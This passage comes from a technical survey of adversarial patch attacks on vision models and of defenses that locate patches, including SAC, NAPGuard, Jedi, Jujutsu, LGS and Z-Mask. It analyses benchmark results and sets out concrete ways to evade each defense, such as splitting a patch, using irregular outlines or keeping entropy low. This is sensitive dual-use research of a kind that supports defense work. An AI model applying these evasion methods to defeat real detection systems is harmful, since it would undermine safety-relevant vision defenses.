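| DM-NAP | 11.62 | 11.62 |

DM-NAP was almost as strong as AdvPatch before the defense, so its advantage afterward came from going undetected. The clean score was again 100 by definition, and the attack and the test used the same detector. The benchmark also matched patches to detectors, so matching alone can't explain why its DM-NAP patches were so much weaker. Results vary elsewhere too. On YOLOv5, *NAPGuard* reports an undefended AP of 35.11 under one of GNAP's dog patches and 49.65 under AdvPatch.

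Against SAC, the better patch for the attacker depends on how much the generator weakens the patch. If the natural-looking patch is nearly as harmful as the noise patch, it is the better choice because SAC doesn't detect it. If it is as weak as in the benchmark, the noise patch is better, because the part SAC fails to remove does more harm than the undetected natural-looking patch.

### Two explanations for the missed patches

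In *NAPGuard*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute the difficulty to high-frequency content, or fine detail where values change quickly from one pixel to the next. They argue that the adversarial part of a patch lies mostly in this detail, and that in natural-looking patches it resembles the detail of the surrounding scene. A localizer that relies on a difference in detail would then miss the patch.

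They built NAPGuard on this idea. It is a YOLOv5 detector with a single class, "patch", and its training uses a sharpened copy of every image:

x_sharp = x − ∇²x

The Laplacian ∇² measures how far each pixel differs from its neighbors, so subtracting it strengthens fine detail in the patch and background alike. The training loss is

(1 − α) · L_d + α · L_a + β · L_p

L_d is the detection loss on the ordinary image, L_a is the detection loss on the sharpened copy, and L_p is the mean squared difference between the network's internal features for the two images, with α = 0.4 and β = 10. The network therefore has to find the patch even when the background is unusually sharp. Before detection, NAPGuard also blurs regions with strong low-frequency content, which Wu and colleagues associate with the natural part of the picture.

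Sharpening raised the AP for finding DM-NAP patches from 54.48 to 98.59, although the training set contained none of them. The blur added only 0.07 more. But sharpening also raised the AP for AdvCloak, a conspicuous patch, from 59.94 to 91.22, so the improvement doesn't show that fine detail distinguishes natural-looking patches from other patches.

Wu and colleagues support that part of the argument with a frequency histogram comparing clean images with AdvPatch and GNAP examples. Two attacks are a narrow basis for a claim about natural-looking patches in general. Some of the difference in the histogram could also come from image processing, because in their dataset they resized the images with natural-looking patches to 416 × 416 pixels but padded those with conspicuous ones. Resizing changes fine detail throughout the image, while padding adds a flat border with a sharp edge.

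Zheng and colleagues compared five attacks and found little difference between the high-frequency content of natural-looking and conspicuous patches. This weakens the simple version of Wu and colleagues' explanation, that one group has more fine detail than the other, but fine detail could still be a cue. A histogram of frequency strengths shows how much detail an image has at each strength but not how that detail is arranged. A convolutional localizer can respond to the arrangement, so it may respond very differently to two patches with the same histogram.

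Zheng and colleagues instead attribute the failures to distance from the data on which the defenses learned. Their evidence is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which passes two sets of images through a classifier and compares the features:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

The vectors μ are the average features, the matrices Σ describe how the features vary together, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. An FID of 0 means that the two sets have the same averages and covariances. Zheng and colleagues give these distances from AdvPatch for patches made against three detectors:

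| Detector | T-SEA | TC-EGA | GNAP | DM-NAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 61.36 | 77.03 | 120.03 | 107.69 |
| Faster R-CNN | 56.59 | 67.86 | 148.76 | 151.51 |
| YOLOv2 | 62.96 | 142.21 | 96.71 | 195.66 |

On the first two detectors, the conspicuous patches are close to one another and the natural-looking ones are further away. On YOLOv2, TC-EGA is an exception that Zheng and colleagues use to support their case. It doesn't look natural, but it lies far from AdvPatch and T-SEA and evades NAPGuard. With NAPGuard in place, YOLOv2's AP was only 47.48 under TC-EGA, compared with 68.44 under AdvPatch and 72.87 under T-SEA. This suggests that unfamiliarity matters more than a natural appearance.

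GNAP's distance on YOLOv2 is harder to explain. GNAP is closer to AdvPatch there than TC-EGA is, so SAC should find at least some of it, but SAC's overlap with GNAP in the benchmark is only 0.07%. If that figure pools all eleven detectors about equally, the overlap on the YOLOv2 patches is at most about 1%.

A larger gap in the evidence is that these distances compare test attacks with one another, while the explanation concerns distance from each defense's training data. The matrices don't include SAC's training patches. The natural-looking patches also aren't closer to clean images by FID. On Faster R-CNN, the distance from clean images is 158.93 for GNAP and 155.54 for DM-NAP, but only 91.39 for AdvPatch. The patches may look natural to people, but by FID they differ from both noise patches and clean scenes.

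The benchmark's mask overlaps are probably better evidence for the training-data explanation than its FID scores. SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard learned from examples of patches, and their overlap is much lower on both natural-looking attacks than on AdvPatch. PAD needs no training on patches, and its overlap barely changes. NutNet learns only from clean images, and its overlap rises for GNAP and falls for DM-NAP. The localizers that miss natural-looking patches therefore seem to be mainly those that learned from a limited set of patches.

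NAPGuard's training set included two of GNAP's dog patches, and Zheng and colleagues also used a dog pattern for GNAP, but NAPGuard's overlap with GNAP was still only 10.59%. A few similar patches in the training set were evidently not enough for NAPGuard to locate GNAP patches accurately.

The two explanations are also compatible. A localizer could use fine detail as its cue, while its training data determines whether it learns to recognize that cue in a picture of a dog.

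### Retraining on natural-looking patches

If unfamiliar patches are the problem, a defender can add them to the training set. Zheng and colleagues retrained three localizers on 60% of their dataset and tested them on the rest. These are the person APs for SAC and NAPGuard:

| Attack | SAC, original | SAC, retrained | NAPGuard, original | NAPGuard, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 51.82 | 71.61 | 83.61 | 86.31 |
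| TC-EGA | 58.16 | 71.36 | 68.51 | 85.30 |
| AdvPatch | 56.53 | 73.29 | 78.45 | 85.10 |
| GNAP | 70.03 | 76.86 | 78.96 | 85.42 |
| DM-NAP | 68.50 | 76.48 | 71.37 | 85.71 |

SAC's AP under GNAP rises by 6.83 points. Since the original SAC marked almost none of GNAP's pixels, nearly all of this gain is probably new protection. After retraining, NAPGuard does about equally well against all five attacks, so natural-looking patches are no longer especially hard for it. This fits the training-data explanation but doesn't rule out the fine-detail one, because a retrained localizer could have learned to use either kind of cue.

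The test mostly measures how well the localizers recognize familiar attacks. Zheng and colleagues kept AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, another attack on person detectors, out of the training set, and SAC still improved on both, from 4.17 to 71.29 on AdvCloak and from 34.27 to 64.47 on AdvTshirt. Wu and colleagues class both attacks as conspicuous. The experiment includes no result for an unfamiliar natural-looking attack, such as one that uses a new generator or depicts a new subject.

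A smaller experiment in the appendix to *Diffusion to Confusion* is less encouraging for the defender. *Diffusion to Confusion* fine-tuned SAC on 10,000 COCO images, each with one of 1,000 diffusion patches pasted at random. With the fine-tuned SAC, YOLOv2's mAP under DM-NAP rose from 11.62 to 29.19, still far below the 62.74 the same detector scored against a generated patch with no adversarial optimization.

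In both experiments, the attackers optimized their patches against the object detector alone, so the scores don't measure how much of the new protection would remain against an attacker who knows the localizer. Such an attacker could add a localizer penalty to the loss and search the same latent space again. With GNAP, the attacker would have to meet both objectives by adjusting 120 numbers, which could be harder than optimizing an unrestricted patch. The attacker could also change the class label or the prompt and start from a picture that the localizer already misses.

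## Fragmented, scattered and irregular patches

An attacker can also change the geometry of a patch. They can split one patch into nearby pieces, for instance by running plain strips through it, or scatter several patches across the image. They can also keep a single solid patch but give it an outline that the localizer wasn't built to detect.

These changes exploit assumptions that help localizers avoid marking ordinary texture. According to *SpaNN*, Jedi discards scattered clusters of high-entropy pixels before it draws a mask. A frequency test by Feng and colleagues ignores regions smaller than 3,000 pixels. SAC's shape completion looks for squares, and NAPGuard can only draw rectangles. Themis covers suspicious regions one at a time to check whether the model's output changes, and it assumes that each image contains at most one patch.

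Breaking up a patch also changes its effect on the protected model. Each value in a convolutional layer depends on a window of the image called its receptive field. If the window is 31 pixels wide, a 20 × 20 patch overlaps it at 50 × 50 = 2,500 positions. Four 10 × 10 patches have the same total area but, if far apart, overlap it at 4 × 40 × 40 = 6,400 positions. *DPAttack* (2020) gives a similar reason for its grid-shaped and asteroid-shaped patches, which are meant to affect more of the detector's features while changing few pixels. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) uses the same relationship for defense, with networks whose small receptive fields limit how many features a patch can corrupt.

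However, an attack can reach more features without changing them enough to matter. *DetectorGuard* (2021) argues that multiple patches need to be close to each other and to the object for a stronger effect, in which case one larger patch could cover them all. An attacker who scatters the pieces to confuse a localizer may therefore weaken the attack.

### Fragments and SAC's shape completion

Suppose SAC's segmenter perfectly marks an isolated 12 × 12 fragment, or 144 pixels. The smallest square that completion looks for is 25 × 25. Even when that square contains the whole fragment, the two differ at 625 − 144 = 481 pixels, which is 77% of the square's area. This exceeds a fixed tolerance γ of 0.5, so completion would ignore the fragment.

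But SAC raises γ whenever no square qualifies, and in the fifth round γ reaches 0.784. Every 25 × 25 square that contains the whole fragment then qualifies. Together these squares cover a 38 × 38 block, so SAC erases the fragment and 1,300 ordinary pixels around it. Even a 2 × 2 speck would qualify in the last round, so a marked fragment can't avoid completion just by being small.

Two fragments are a different matter. If the segmenter marks T pixels in the whole image, the distance formula that Liu and colleagues use can be rearranged to show that a square of side s qualifies only if

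overlap ≥ T/2 + (1 − γ)s²/2

Since γ is always below 1, the square must contain more than half of all the marked pixels in the image. If two equal fragments are 200 pixels apart, no square on SAC's list can do this, because the largest is 125 pixels wide. Completion finds nothing in any round, and SAC treats the image as having no patch. The standard pipeline blacks out only the completed mask, so both fragments reach the detector even though the segmenter marked all their pixels. The same would happen with two 70 × 70 patches.

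Completion can cover the larger of two unequal fragments and leave the smaller in place. If two fragments are close together, it may join them. Two 12 × 12 fragments side by side with a 40-pixel gap fit inside a 75 × 75 square, which qualifies in the tenth round. SAC then blacks out at least 5,625 pixels to remove 288, and may cover the object the detector needs to find.

Liu and colleagues handle patches of unknown shape by erasing the union of the segmenter's mask and the completed mask. SAC then removes both distant fragments exactly as the segmenter marked them. The attacker gains only if the segmenter misses some of the fragments' pixels, since completion no longer recovers them. Completion added only a few points of mAP in the earlier ablation, so losing it might not lower mAP much by itself.

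Small pieces may well be harder for a segmenter to recognize. Zheng and colleagues found that the defenses in their benchmark generally located larger patches more accurately. But they varied the size of whole patches, so the result doesn't show how well a segmenter would locate a piece with other pieces nearby.

### A patch split by a cross

The clearest test of a split patch is the grayscale attack on Feng and colleagues' 2022 distribution clamping defense. The defense tests in sequence for fine detail, clustered bright hues and rare colors.

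The frequency test slides an 8 × 8 window over the image and measures fine detail with the discrete cosine transform, which separates coarse patterns from fine ones. It ignores windows that contain an edge in a depth map, because the outlines of real objects are also sharp. It then takes the largest region with strong detail and blacks out a rectangle there if the region has at least 3,000 pixels, fills at least 70% of its bounding rectangle and has a high enough average score.

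The hue test blacks out a pixel if the 9 × 9 window around it contains at least 11 of 16 hue groups and has high average saturation. The color test divides all colors into 4,096 groups and keeps the 1,362 that are common enough in the training images. It changes any other color to the nearest color in those groups.

An outside evaluation team from GARD, a research program of the US defense agency DARPA, designed the grayscale patch to get past all three tests. The gray gets past the hue test, and the eight-pixel-wide white cross divides the patch into quarters to break up the region that the frequency test looks for. With all three tests, the defense changed an average of about 7,600 patch pixels per image, roughly the area of an 87 × 87 square. The cross would cut a square of that size into four pieces of about 1,560 pixels each, well below the 3,000-pixel minimum.

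The table compares mAP under this patch with mAP under the other adaptive attack, in which the cross could be any single color.

| Defense | Ordinary patch | Patch with white cross | Patch with cross of any color |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.33 | – | – |
| Frequency test only | 33.67 | 31.33 | 18.33 |
| All three tests | 44.33 | 38.00 | 43.33 |

In the last row, the patch with the white cross is gray and the other has muted colors. Both keep their full color when only the frequency test is active, so the middle row better measures the effect of splitting. In that row, the white cross lowers mAP by only 2.34 points compared with the ordinary patch, while the cross whose color the attacker can choose removes the defense's entire benefit. Feng and colleagues suggest that the attacker can use this color to influence the detector. The white cross may also do worse because its sharp edges against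 dark pixels add to the fine detail that the test measures.

The missing scores in the first row make the 38.00 hard to interpret. The earlier surviving gain of 75% assumes that the gray patch harms an undefended detector as much as the ordinary patch does. But removing color restricts the attacker, so the gray patch may do less damage. If it left the undefended detector at 30, for example, the defense would have added only 8 points, and the surviving gain would be 32%. The 18.33 for the colored patch suggests that the cross shape doesn't weaken an attack much, so any loss of strength probably comes from removing color.

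On the undefended detector, the ordinary patch raised the number of false objects per image from 0.81 to 7.2 but hardly changed the share of real objects the detector found. With the defense in place, the gray patch still produced 3.3 false objects per image. Because the attack mainly added false objects, the results provide little evidence about whether a split patch can hide a car or a pedestrian.

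The same cross would probably not help against SAC's shape completion. In a 100 × 100 pixel patch, it leaves four squares of 46 × 46 pixels. If the segmenter marks only those squares, its mask differs from the full patch by 1,536 pixels, or 15%, and shape completion covers the whole patch in its second round.

### Several patches in one image

Zheng and colleagues tested one, two and three non-adaptive T-SEA patches. These are some of the person APs on the detector YOLOv3:

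| Defense | One patch | Two patches | Three patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.20 | 29.83 | 27.14 |
| SAC | 61.92 | 58.51 | 57.33 |
| Adyolo | 71.08 | 67.42 | 63.84 |
| Jedi | 68.37 | 64.19 | 62.40 |
| PAD | 86.57 | 80.24 | 81.31 |
| NAPGuard | 87.37 | 85.23 | 83.10 |

Extra patches make the attack stronger but don't make the defenses noticeably less useful. From one patch to three, SAC's score falls by 4.59 points and the undefended score falls by 5.06, so SAC's gain over no defense stays almost constant, at 29.7, 28.7 and 30.2 points for one, two and three patches. On Faster R-CNN, the gain rises slightly, from 23.7 to 24.9. Among the nine uncertified defenses, Adyolo loses the most gain on YOLOv3, at 2.2 points.

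SAC's result is surprising because a square must contain more than half the marked pixels, so completion should find no square when three equal patches are far apart. Perhaps the patches were close enough for one square to cover most of their pixels, or the segmenter marked much more of one patch than of the others. Erasing the union of both masks would also explain the result. Without the patches' spacing or total area, the scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

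*SpaNN* offers a more controlled comparison for object detection because it keeps the total patch area fixed, with either one patch covering 20% of the object's box or two identical patches covering 10% each. Accuracy is how often a defense correctly classifies an image as attacked or clean, using only attacks that fooled the model. On INRIA-Person, Jedi's accuracy fell from 68.9% with one patch to 62.3% with two, as expected given that it discards scattered clusters. NAPGuard's accuracy rose from 65.9% to 70.5%, and Themis's also rose.

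For ImageNet classification, every patch was 32 × 32 pixels, so the total area grew with the number of patches. As that number rose from one to four, NAPGuard improved from 69.8% to 88.7%, while Themis dropped from 97.7% to 57.8%. Themis raises an alarm when covering one suspicious region changes the prediction. With several patches, the uncovered ones may be enough to maintain the wrong prediction.

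These tests measure whether a defense raises an alarm, which is easier than removing every patch. If a localizer has a 90% chance of finding each patch independently, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one of two patches but only an 81% chance of finding both. Scattering therefore helps a defender who only needs an alarm, but it helps an attacker if one missed patch is enough to fool the model. *Fight Fire with Fire* also reports detection rather than removal of every patch, detecting 149 of 150 attacked images with three to eight patches each. Its method adds defensive patches to the image, which can work without overlapping the attacker's patches.

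Certified defenses can handle several patches in principle, but the computation grows quickly with the number of patches. *PatchCleanser* (2021) tries a set of masks that includes at least one covering the patch. For several patches, it must try every combination of as many masks as there are patches. If 36 masks were enough for one patch, two patches would require 630 pairs and three would require 7,140 triples. Zheng and colleagues report no three-patch scores for either of the certified defenses they tested.

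### Unexpected outlines

A patch in one piece can also defeat a search for squares, and how far it extends matters more than whether it is square. A strip 250 pixels long and 40 wide has 10,000 pixels, as many as a 100 × 100 patch. SAC's largest square is 125 pixels wide and can contain at most 125 × 40 = 5,000 of the strip's pixels, or half, so completion never covers the strip, however well the segmenter marks it. A disc of the same area is about 113 pixels across and fits inside the largest square, so completion covers it in the second round.

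In their own shape test, Liu and colleagues kept the number of pixels approximately equal across shapes, so smaller patches don't explain SAC's good results. But they used the union of both masks, so the test doesn't show that completion works on those shapes.

The shape test by Zheng and colleagues is much harder to interpret, because every shape comes from a different attack. These are the person APs for four of the nine defenses:

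| Defense | Square (T-SEA) | Rectangle (AdvCloak) | Circle (AdvSticker) | Dog shape (UPC) | Cartoon pattern (LAPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 48.89 | 4.17 | 40.42 | 52.36 | 54.20 |
| PAD | 79.85 | 59.04 | 78.58 | 84.19 | 85.28 |
| NAPGuard | 78.54 | 52.21 | 75.49 | 74.09 | 77.36 |
| NutNet | 81.94 | 64.14 | 83.12 | 82.83 | 83.42 |

According to the original caption, a lower AP means a better defense, which contradicts the rest of the paper. Zheng and colleagues describe NutNet and PAD, which have the highest scores, as consistently robust across the shapes. The caption would fit their table on appearing attacks, where a lower AP is better.

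SAC's score of 4.17 on AdvCloak may reflect a stronger attack rather than a failure on rectangles, since all nine defenses score lowest on AdvCloak, including those that don't assume any shape. There are no undefended scores to check this. Retraining SAC on other attacks raised its score sharply, and even GAP, an older dataset of patches, brought it to 63.19. If the search for squares stayed the same, the main problem was the segmenter.

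Zheng and colleagues say that NAPGuard does worse on irregular shapes than on squares and rectangles because it draws rectangular boxes and was trained only on rectangular patches. But in their results, NAPGuard scores lowest on rectangles. Its scores on the other shapes are only 1 to 4 points below its score on squares, and the change of attack could easily explain that difference.

### Choosing where the pieces go

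An attacker who splits up a patch also has to decide where to put the pieces. *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images* (2023) divides the box around an object into a grid, covers one cell at a time, and attacks the cells that affect the detector most when covered. Covering a cell directly measures the effect of a large change, whereas a gradient only describes the effect of small changes to the pixels.

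Zhu and colleagues instead optimize the positions and sizes of ten rectangles by gradient descent. A hard-edged rectangle gives no useful gradient for its position, because each pixel is either inside or outside, so they let the mask fade smoothly from 1 to 0 across each edge. The attack alternates between updating the rectangles and updating the texture inside them, and gradually raises the penalties on area and texture.

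Zhu and colleagues' patch detector was a classifier that judged the whole image, so their attack didn't have to evade a localizer. In one example image, the classifier gave a single-patch attack, AdvPatch, a 67% probability of being adversarial. Attacks with two and four rectangles in fixed positions scored 72% and 60%, and one with seven patches scored 57%, all above the 50% threshold. Zhu and colleagues' patches scored 24%. In this example, using more pieces wasn't enough by itself to evade the classifier, and the successful attack also optimized the pieces' positions and texture.

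Few published tests use sparse, grid-like or distributed patches against a localizer, and tests of a fragmented patch optimized against a trained patch segmenter are especially hard to find. Even *SpaNN*, which is designed for multiple patches, used only single patches in its adaptive test. An attacker could combine the movable rectangles with a hinge penalty on the segmenter's scores. Against SAC's standard pipeline, the attacker might not need the penalty, because two equally marked pieces would be enough if they were far enough apart and still fooled the detector.

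## Localizers that test a fixed property, and what evading them costs

Several localizers test for a fixed property instead of learning from examples. The property may be sharp pixel changes, high entropy, a strong influence on the model's output or unusually large internal activations. How much an attacker must give up to avoid the property depends on whether the patch needs it to work or merely tends to have it when optimized without constraints.

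### Necessary and incidental properties

Let q(δ) be the measured property and t the detection threshold. Let S(t) be the highest attack success rate that any patch with q(δ) ≤ t could reach on the undefended model, and S(∞) the highest rate for any patch at all. The cost of evasion is then

S(∞) − S(t)

S(t) is close to zero if the property is necessary for the attack, so the defense holds even against an attacker who knows everything about it. If the property is incidental, evading the localizer barely weakens the attack, and S(t) stays close to S(∞).

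No one can compute S(t) for a real network, and a weak search makes evasion look harder than it is. A failed evasion attack is therefore only weak evidence that a strong patch must have the property the localizer tests. A single strong patch that scores below the threshold refutes that claim, at least for that model, patch size and threshold.

*Saliuitl Ensemble Salience Guided Recovery of Adversarial Patches against CNNs* (2025) lists reliance on fixed thresholds, such as those on entropy and hidden activations, as a major shortcoming of existing defenses. This reliance would be much less of a problem if effective patches always had to exceed the thresholds.

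### Local gradient smoothing

Naseer and colleagues built local gradient smoothing (LGS) to dampen sharp pixel changes. For each pixel, LGS measures

G = √( (∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)² )

where a and b are the horizontal and vertical directions. It rescales G so that the sharpest point in the image scores 1 and the smoothest scores 0, which gives a map g. It then averages g over overlapping 15 × 15 windows and sets g to zero in every window whose average is 0.1 or less. Finally, it darkens what remains:

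x → x ⊙ (1 − 2.3g)

The product 2.3g is capped at 1, so any pixel with g above about 0.43 turns black. A pixel with g = 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness.

An attacker can evade this test by adding a smoothness penalty to the loss. If ḡ is a window's average, the attacker raises

J = L_model(f(x'), y) − λ · mean over windows of max(0, ḡ − 0.1 + κ)

where κ is a safety margin. Once every window on the patch is below the threshold, LGS leaves the patch alone.

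Passing the test may not require a very smooth patch. If the sharpest edge in the picture has G = 1, the threshold allows an average G of about 25 brightness levels. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 on a plain background, neighboring pixels differ by at most 16 levels in each direction, so G is at most 16√2, or about 23 levels. Every such patch passes the test, although it may be too faint to fool the model.

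An attacker can also exploit the rescaling. If the sharpest edge in the scene has G = 0.5, adding one point with G = 1 halves the score of everything else. That point adds less than 0.005 to a window's average. Naseer and colleagues don't report an attack that uses this.

Naseer and colleagues tested LGS with BPDA, treating the defense as the identity function when computing gradients. The attack reached its target label on 88% of images without a defense and 18% with LGS. They attribute the drop to LGS suppressing the patch's activity. Chiang and colleagues instead differentiated through the darkening step itself, and their attack cut accuracy to 14% at the same patch size. Their attack only needed to cause a wrong label, which is easier than reaching a chosen one, so the change in how gradients were computed may not explain the whole difference in results.

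Liu and colleagues also included LGS in their comparison with SAC. The scores are mAP, and the surviving gain is calculated from them.

| Dataset and patch size | No defense | LGS, non-adaptive attack | LGS, adaptive attack | Surviving gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 75 × 75 | 19.8 | 36.8 | 20.8 | 6% |
| COCO, 100 × 100 | 14.4 | 35.2 | 15.9 | 7% |
| COCO, 125 × 125 | 9.9 | 32.8 | 12.2 | 10% |
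| xView, 50 × 50 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 8.2 | −6% |
| xView, 75 × 75 | 7.1 | 10.9 | 6.5 | −16% |
| xView, 100 × 100 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 5.4 | 2% |

LGS also lowered mAP on clean images, from 49.0 to 42.7 on COCO and from 27.2 to 19.1 on xView, so a defender facing an informed attacker gives up detection performance for almost no benefit.

This adaptive attack approximated the defense's gradient and did not use a smoothness penalty, so its results don't show whether the patches evaded localization. The patches may have become smooth enough for LGS to miss, or LGS may have marked them but left enough of the pattern to fool the detector. LGS darkens pixels by an amount that depends on the patch, so the attacker still has some control over what the detector receives. A defense that fills the marked region with one flat color would remove that control.

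### Jedi and entropy

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, propose a different property, Shannon entropy. For a window of an image, it is

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

where p_k is the share of pixels with value k. A window in which all 256 brightness values are equally common has an entropy of 8 bits. A window of one color has an entropy of 0.

Jedi slides a window across the image to make a map of local entropy and keeps the regions above

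threshold = μ + (w₁ + w₂)σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in clean images, w₁ reflects how much risk the defender accepts, and w₂ adjusts the threshold to the current image. Jedi removes scattered regions, then turns the rest into a mask using a small autoencoder, a network that here completes partial shapes. It then fills the masked area with content blended from the surrounding pixels.

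Two observations support using entropy to locate patches. In 50 × 50 crops, patches had a mean entropy about 30% higher than natural images. When Tarchoun and colleagues started an attack from a single-color patch, the patch's entropy rose past that of natural images and came close to that of random noise. They suggest that a patch must contain a lot of information in a small area, especially if it has to work on many images.

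Neither observation shows that a patch needs high entropy. An optimizer that adjusts each pixel separately will produce many different values, whether or not the attack depends on them. To find out, Tarchoun and colleagues built an attack with an entropy limit:

change the model's label on most images, subject to H(δ) ≤ H_max

Entropy has no useful gradient here, so the attack alternated ordinary patch training with a search. At regular intervals, it checked the patch's entropy. If the entropy was above the limit, the attack picked several color values at random and tried replacing each with the nearest color already in the patch. It kept the replacement that gave the highest success rate, and repeated this until the patch met the limit.

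The tests limited patch entropy to 7 and 5 bits and measured attacks on classifying PASCAL VOC images. The low-entropy patches got past Jedi more often, but their success rate fell from 64% to 8%. Taken at face value, these results mean that evading Jedi left the attacker with a nearly useless patch.

However, the search was probably poor. Ordinary updates can give every pixel a new value, and the search then has to merge those values again, trying a few random candidates at a time. The color clamping that weakened one of the attacks on Feng and colleagues' defense had a similar fault, because each stage undid the other's changes.

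Entropy as Jedi measures it also doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged. A half-black, half-white window has an entropy of 1 bit whether the colors form two plain halves or a fine checkerboard. A 50 × 50 patch in two colors can take 2²⁵⁰⁰ forms, none with an entropy above 1 bit. An attacker could therefore fix a small palette and optimize only the arrangement. For example, if each color channel is either fully on or fully off, there are eight colors and at most 3 bits of entropy, but the patch can still be very noisy. Resizing or photographing the patch would blend neighboring pixels and raise the entropy, so this might work only for digital patches. A low entropy limit by itself still leaves an attacker many possible patches, though it isn't clear how effective they would be.

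Tarchoun and colleagues also tested Jedi against GNAP, which searches a GAN for natural-looking patches, and report that Jedi restored up to 76% of the detections GNAP had suppressed. They conclude that effective patches may need high entropy even when they look natural, but acknowledge that their evidence is empirical and that the claim still needs a theoretical proof. One of their results fits the claim poorly. In a row labelled as GNAP on the pedestrian dataset INRIA-Person, Jedi located only 38.8% of patches with a mask IoU above 0.5, compared with 73.1% for LGS. The label may be wrong, because they list a different attack for that dataset elsewhere.

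### Jujutsu and saliency

*Jujutsu* combines two tests. The first assumes that a patch has an unusually strong influence on the classifier's output. It uses SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the image many times and averages the gradient of the predicted class's score:

M = (1/n) Σ ∂F/∂x, evaluated at x + noise

Jujutsu blurs the resulting saliency map so that isolated peaks fade, then draws a box around the highest point. On ImageNet, the box covers about 20% of the image.

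Ordinary objects are salient too, so the second test pastes the contents of the box into two other images, over the regions that matter least to the classifier. If both images get the original image's label, Jujutsu treats the box as a patch. A patch that makes the classifier label everything a toaster usually transfers its label this way, while a piece of a dog's ear usually doesn't. A GAN then redraws some or all of the box in the original image. If that image's label stays the same, Jujutsu treats the detection as a false alarm.

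To evade the first test, the adaptive attack raises

J = log P(target) − β · ‖M_P‖²

where M_P is the saliency inside the patch. The gradient of this penalty involves second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in networks built from ReLU units. The attack therefore replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. It used patches covering 7% of the image, tried four values of β and kept the best.

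Average success fell from 99% for ordinary patches on undefended models to 4.9% for the evasion attack. *Jujutsu* attributes the drop to a direct conflict, since the first term increases the patch's influence and the second reduces it.

Low saliency conflicts less directly with control of the label, because saliency measures the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, not the effect of removing the patch. Where the model's response has levelled off, a tiny change does little even though the patch as a whole may determine the label. The penalty also pushes all the saliency in the patch toward zero, when the attacker only needs the highest point to lie elsewhere. A hinge on the difference between the highest saliency inside the patch and the highest outside it would be a looser constraint, although the published attack did stop once a patch had escaped the box.

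Computing the penalty was also slow. The evasion attack trained on 200 images for 20 passes, compared with 2,000 images for 30 passes in the ordinary attack, and averaged 5 noisy copies instead of 50. One patch for a dataset of scenes still took about 18 days. The 4.9% therefore reflects much less training data as well as a harder goal.

A second adaptive attack in the same paper supports this suspicion. It ignored saliency and instead trained patches to work with half their pixels missing, which exploits a setting where Jujutsu repairs only half of the box. Even when Jujutsu repaired the whole box, these patches succeeded 22% of the time on average, over four times the rate of the attack designed to avoid detection. On ImageNet, 23.5% of the attacked images went undetected, while the patch's success rate without the defense was 76.8%. Evading Jujutsu lowered the success rate, but by less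 than the detection-avoiding attack suggests.

The transplant test depends on a narrower property: the patch must push different images toward the same label. This is useful for a universal, targeted attack but unnecessary for a patch made for a single image. *Jujutsu* limits its claims to universal targeted patches and reports little success extending the defense to untargeted patches. Without the transplant test, accuracy under untargeted attack was 55.15%, and the false positive rate rose to 44%.

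### Z-Mask and internal activations

Z-Mask looks inside the protected model. In *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis* (2022), Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues start from the observation that patches cause abnormally large values in a network's layers. For each channel of selected layers, Z-Mask computes

z = (h − μ) / σ

where h is the activation, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation on clean images. It averages these scores over large and then smaller windows, which suppresses isolated spikes and keeps connected regions. Early layers show where the unusual activity is, while deeper layers help separate patches from harmless objects. Z-Mask combines the two maps and blacks out the marked region only if its average score exceeds a detection threshold.

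Most of their adaptive tests concern semantic segmentation, where the protected model labels each pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. The score is the mean IoU across classes, counting only pixels outside the patch. On the model DDRNet, a large patch reduced the score from 0.778 to 0.532. With Z-Mask, the score was 0.691.

Rossolini and colleagues then gave the attacker full access to the defense. Their Mask-Attack raises

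J = (1 − α) · L_mask + α · L_model

where L_mask is the cross-entropy between Z-Mask's mask and the true one. The Flag-Attack replaces L_mask with a term that pushes the average score below the detection threshold. They tried values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Neither attack did more damage than ordinary patches had done, and when Z-Mask stopped detecting the patch, the patch had stopped working.

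They argue that an attacker must reduce the activations to escape, which inevitably weakens the patch. In a related experiment, they penalized activation without attacking the mask, and patches with smaller activations did less harm. This is better evidence than the adaptive scores alone because it shows activation and harm falling together over a range of settings.

It still doesn't show that a patch has to over-activate channels to change a prediction. Suppose changing a prediction takes a total shift of 12 standard deviations across equally weighted channels. Two channels could each shift by 6, which would stand out, or 24 channels could each shift by 0.5, which would look normal. An optimizer that isn't penalized for concentrating the change may well do so. Real channels interact, so spreading the change may not always be possible, but testing whether over-activation is necessary requires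 searching for a patch that does it.

The Mask-Attack wasn't well suited to that search because it maximizes the mask's overall error, which has the same drawbacks as attacking a segmenter through its training loss. The Flag-Attack has a more suitable aim, but it never beat the ordinary patch either, so its search may have failed. The scoring rule also favors the defense's premise, because a patch has to disturb pixels outside its own borders to lower the score, and that probably takes stronger activations than changing the label of a single object.

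### Why faint patches get past Jedi and Jujutsu

Effective patches don't always need high entropy or high saliency, as measured by Jedi and Jujutsu respectively. In Dutta and Zhang's tests, IAP produced the target label on 78.6% of images protected by Jedi and 99.8% of those protected by Jujutsu.

Keeping a patch faint can directly limit its entropy. On a plain background, a perturbation budget of 16/255 allows each channel at most 33 different values, which caps the entropy at log₂ 33, or about 5.04 bits. That is almost exactly the stricter entropy limit that Tarchoun and colleagues imposed. On a busy background the entropy may be higher, but much of it was already in the image before the attack.

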